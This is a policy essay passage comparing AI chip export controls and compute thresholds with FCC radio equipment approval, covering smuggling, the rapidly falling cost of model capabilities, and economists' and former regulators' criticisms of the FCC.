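A chip smuggler's entire profit comes from the violation. The average radar fine was less than the price of one restricted chip. American export law allows much heavier penalties, including prison, but they deter only people whom prosecutors can arrest. American prosecutors have reached sellers and middlemen in the United States, but they cannot seize servers in China. Taiwan has reportedly indicted Nvidia employees over similar exports.

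Some buyers may also have government support. Investigators searching public records found universities and research institutions among the Chinese buyers. This suggests that the buyers had little fear of their own authorities, though it does not show that Beijing organised any smuggling. The FCC has never had to plan for rooftop radio owners who could call on a state's engineers to defeat the lock.

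### Where chips are easier to oversee

Advocates of regulating computing power have built their case on features that it has and spectrum lacks. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a 2024 argument by Sastry and colleagues that officials can detect and measure large amounts of computing power, and that a supplier can withhold it. A handful of firms control chip design, chip manufacture and the specialised equipment that the factories need.

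An agreement with Nvidia alone would cover most of the AI chips that American companies sell. Nvidia imposed its location software on foreign cloud companies without a statute or field agents. The FCC has no equivalent point of control, as its long pursuit of the sellers of "10-metre" radios showed.

Concentration also has drawbacks. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* points out that the features that help governments control computing power also help the companies that own it keep everyone else out. A chip rule that depends on the cooperation of one or two suppliers gives them considerable influence over its terms.

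The largest AI data centres are hard to hide and slow to build, whereas an installer can put up a rooftop radio in an afternoon. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that a site of that size takes about two years to build.

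This advantage shrinks quickly at smaller sizes. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. The remote-access rule applies from about 760 H100s, roughly 2,000 times fewer. Satellites would not detect a cluster of that size, and its chips would cost perhaps $23 million, which is too much for a hobbyist but easily affordable for a medium-sized company.

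The amount of compute to oversee is also growing. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises 2.5-fold a year. To keep up, an export agency would need much better tools or many more staff.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that policies relying on hardware controls tend to assume, without demonstrating, that the necessary technology will work. That criticism applies more to expiring licences and tamper-proof enclosures than to inventories or timed location checks, which companies can already carry out.

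### Limits that go out of date

The formula for how a radio signal weakens contains only distance and frequency, so one watt from a router travels as far today as it did when the FCC set the limit. Radio rules do become obsolete when people start using spectrum differently, as the scanner rule did when phones went digital, but this usually takes years.

Limits on computing power go out of date much faster, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and estimated that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's models could answer 75 per cent of the questions on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question.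 Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

The price of reaching a given score falls seven- to tenfold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. It falls fastest at first, at about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches the score, and slows to less than fivefold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, a threshold set at the leading edge, where regulators tend to want one, would go out of date fastest.

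The figure of 13 should not be treated as precise. Test scores are an imperfect proxy for useful work, as Roodman and Bye acknowledge, and a price includes a company's profit or loss as well as its computing costs. Earlier estimates also differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of about threefold a year on a mathematics test and others as high as a thousandfold at some levels of performance. All of them show the price falling fast, and even the lowest rate would outpace any radio rule.

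Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in price. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023. If the price of a given result fell 13-fold in a year, the remaining factor of nearly nine must have come mostly from things a rule about chips doesn't affect, such as better software, more efficient models and changes in what companies charge.

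These estimates measure the cost of running models, not training them, so they do not translate directly into a limit on cluster size. Suppose that 760 H100s are just enough to train a model with some dangerous ability, and that the computation required falls threefold a year. About 250 chips would be enough after one year, and about 84 after two. If the requirement fell 13-fold a year, about 58 chips would be enough after one year and five after two. A radio regulator would have the same problem if a one-watt router caused as much interference next year as a 13-watt one does now.

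The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. More and more ordinary commercial models therefore exceed any fixed compute threshold. At the same time, the ability that worried the regulator becomes available below it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several tests. Gaming cards are largely exempt from the chip rules.

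A regulator could limit a model's ability instead, but there is no agreed way to measure it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would commit not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shares the aim and published Anthropic's own figures, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems, so a company could make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

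A limit on training compute has a similar gap. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that policymakers may underestimate a model if they ignore the compute it uses when answering. It adds that companies do not always track exactly how much compute they used in training, and could claim that some of it was wasted or belonged to another model. A router maker cannot make a similar excuse about power at the antenna, because the laboratory measures it.

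### Is the FCC itself a good model?

Some critics doubt that anyone should copy the FCC, even for radio. Their objections concern different parts of the agency's work, and several have little to do with how it approves equipment.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, argued against licensing AI in *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), published by Brookings, a Washington think tank. He was replying to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had asked Congress for an agency to license AI development above a certain scale. Wheeler had overseen more than three million spectrum licences, which in his experience began as a way to protect the public from interference and ended up protecting the businesses that held them. He argued that a licence shuts out everyone who lacks one, and that the holders use the resulting wealth to gain political influence.

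Wheeler also doubts that licences would work, because free models are easy to get. He compares their users to pirate broadcasters. The FCC found one running a station from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and a shop-bought transmitter.

Wheeler's objection to exclusive privileges hardly applies to equipment approval, which anyone whose product passes the tests can get. He praises the FCC's device standards. His favourite example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet limits on its radio emissions, though its maker could otherwise design it freely. He wants AI rules to work the same way, with standards of conduct for every provider, a new expert agency to write and enforce them, and no licences reserved for a few companies.

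The FCC could regulate Elmo by its effects because a laboratory can measure them before the toy goes on sale, but Wheeler's standards of conduct would mostly apply after someone had used AI to defraud or discriminate. That is reasonable for fraud, which courts can punish and partly put right. It is much less reasonable for help with a biological weapon, and Wheeler gives such dangers little weight compared with nearer problems. His point about pirates is also much stronger for models than for chips, since nobody makes advanced chips at home.

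The incumbents he worries about are a concern for hardware, though. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) describes chips and cloud computing as possible chokepoints, and argues that governments should regulate how dominant firms behave instead of technical details that soon change. It recommends requiring fair access to computing power, subject to national security and safety protections. A chip rule with expensive security requirements could undermine that goal if only the largest suppliers could afford to comply.

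Economists have a different complaint, that the government should not decide who uses which frequencies at all. Ronald Coase made the case in a 1959 article about the FCC. Essential Scholars (2023) explains that Coase wanted to get the most value out of the spectrum, not to minimise interference, and proposed property rights in frequencies that people could buy and sell. Policymakers took decades to accept the idea. In 1977 two FCC members gave spectrum auctions almost no chance of happening, and the agency did not hold its first one until 1994.

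Thomas Hazlett, an economist who has studied the FCC for decades, goes further in The American Interest. He argues that anyone with a new wireless idea has had to ask regulators for permission, and that regulators have relied on evidence from the established companies the idea would threaten. His example is General Electric, which wanted medical devices to send patients' data on frequencies that Boeing used for testing aircraft. Hazlett does not claim to know who should have won, and thinks the FCC did not know either. He would make the two sides bid for the frequencies. He also views exclusive rights much more favourably than Wheeler does, because he credits flexible, auctioned licences with making the smartphone industry possible.

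Defenders of regulation often say that radio was in chaos before Congress stepped in. According to Overcoming Bias' *Hazlett's Political Spectrum*, a review of one of his books, Hazlett replies that the chaos lasted only from July 1926 to February 1927. It began when Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover announced that his department would stop policing the airwaves, and some 200 new stations joined the 550 already broadcasting. But the same history can equally support regulation, since the chaos started when enforcement stopped. Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, credit Coase with redefining the debate and return to the history of the public interest in radio to answer him.

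Coase and Hazlett criticise how the FCC allocates spectrum, and most of their criticism does not apply to equipment approval. Private owners of frequencies would still need to know that other people's devices would not transmit on those frequencies. Hazlett does oppose more complex rules for transmitters and receivers, but that is an argument only against adding to the tests.

Bargaining would also work less well for AI than for radio. Two neighbouring radio users can identify each other and agree on a price, but the victims of a misused model cannot negotiate with its owner beforehand because neither knows who the other will be.

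However, the economists' criticism does apply to some chip policy. Officials chose the cap on chip sales to China in the January 2026 export rule, much as officials once chose who could broadcast. By analogy with Coase's broader point, a chip rule that aimed to stop all smuggling might cost honest buyers more than stopping the last few smuggled chips was worth.

A third critic, Jamison, would abolish the agency. In *Disbanding the Federal Communications Commission*, Jamison argues that the telephone monopolies and broadcasting scarcity that justified the FCC have gone, and that presidents of both parties have since drawn it into politics. Jamison would still keep equipment authorisation, and suggests moving it to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency.

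His worry about politics is still relevant to approvals. Measuring a router's power in a laboratory leaves little room for favouritism, but deciding which foreign-made routers deserve an exemption leaves officials much more. Chip export licences are more like the exemptions, because they depend on judgements about countries and buyers.

The most direct criticism of equipment approval comes from supporters of shared spectrum. *Policing the Spectrum Commons* (Weiser and Hatfield, 2005) argues that certifying devices, and even requiring them to listen before they transmit, does not ensure that buyers will follow the rules. Some will break them if they benefit from it, as users of illegal citizens band amplifiers did. Weiser and Hatfield wanted the FCC to combine its own enforcement with that of user groups, companies and private standards bodies. For example, it could ask an engineering association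 to solve a problem and report back, then take over if the association failed.
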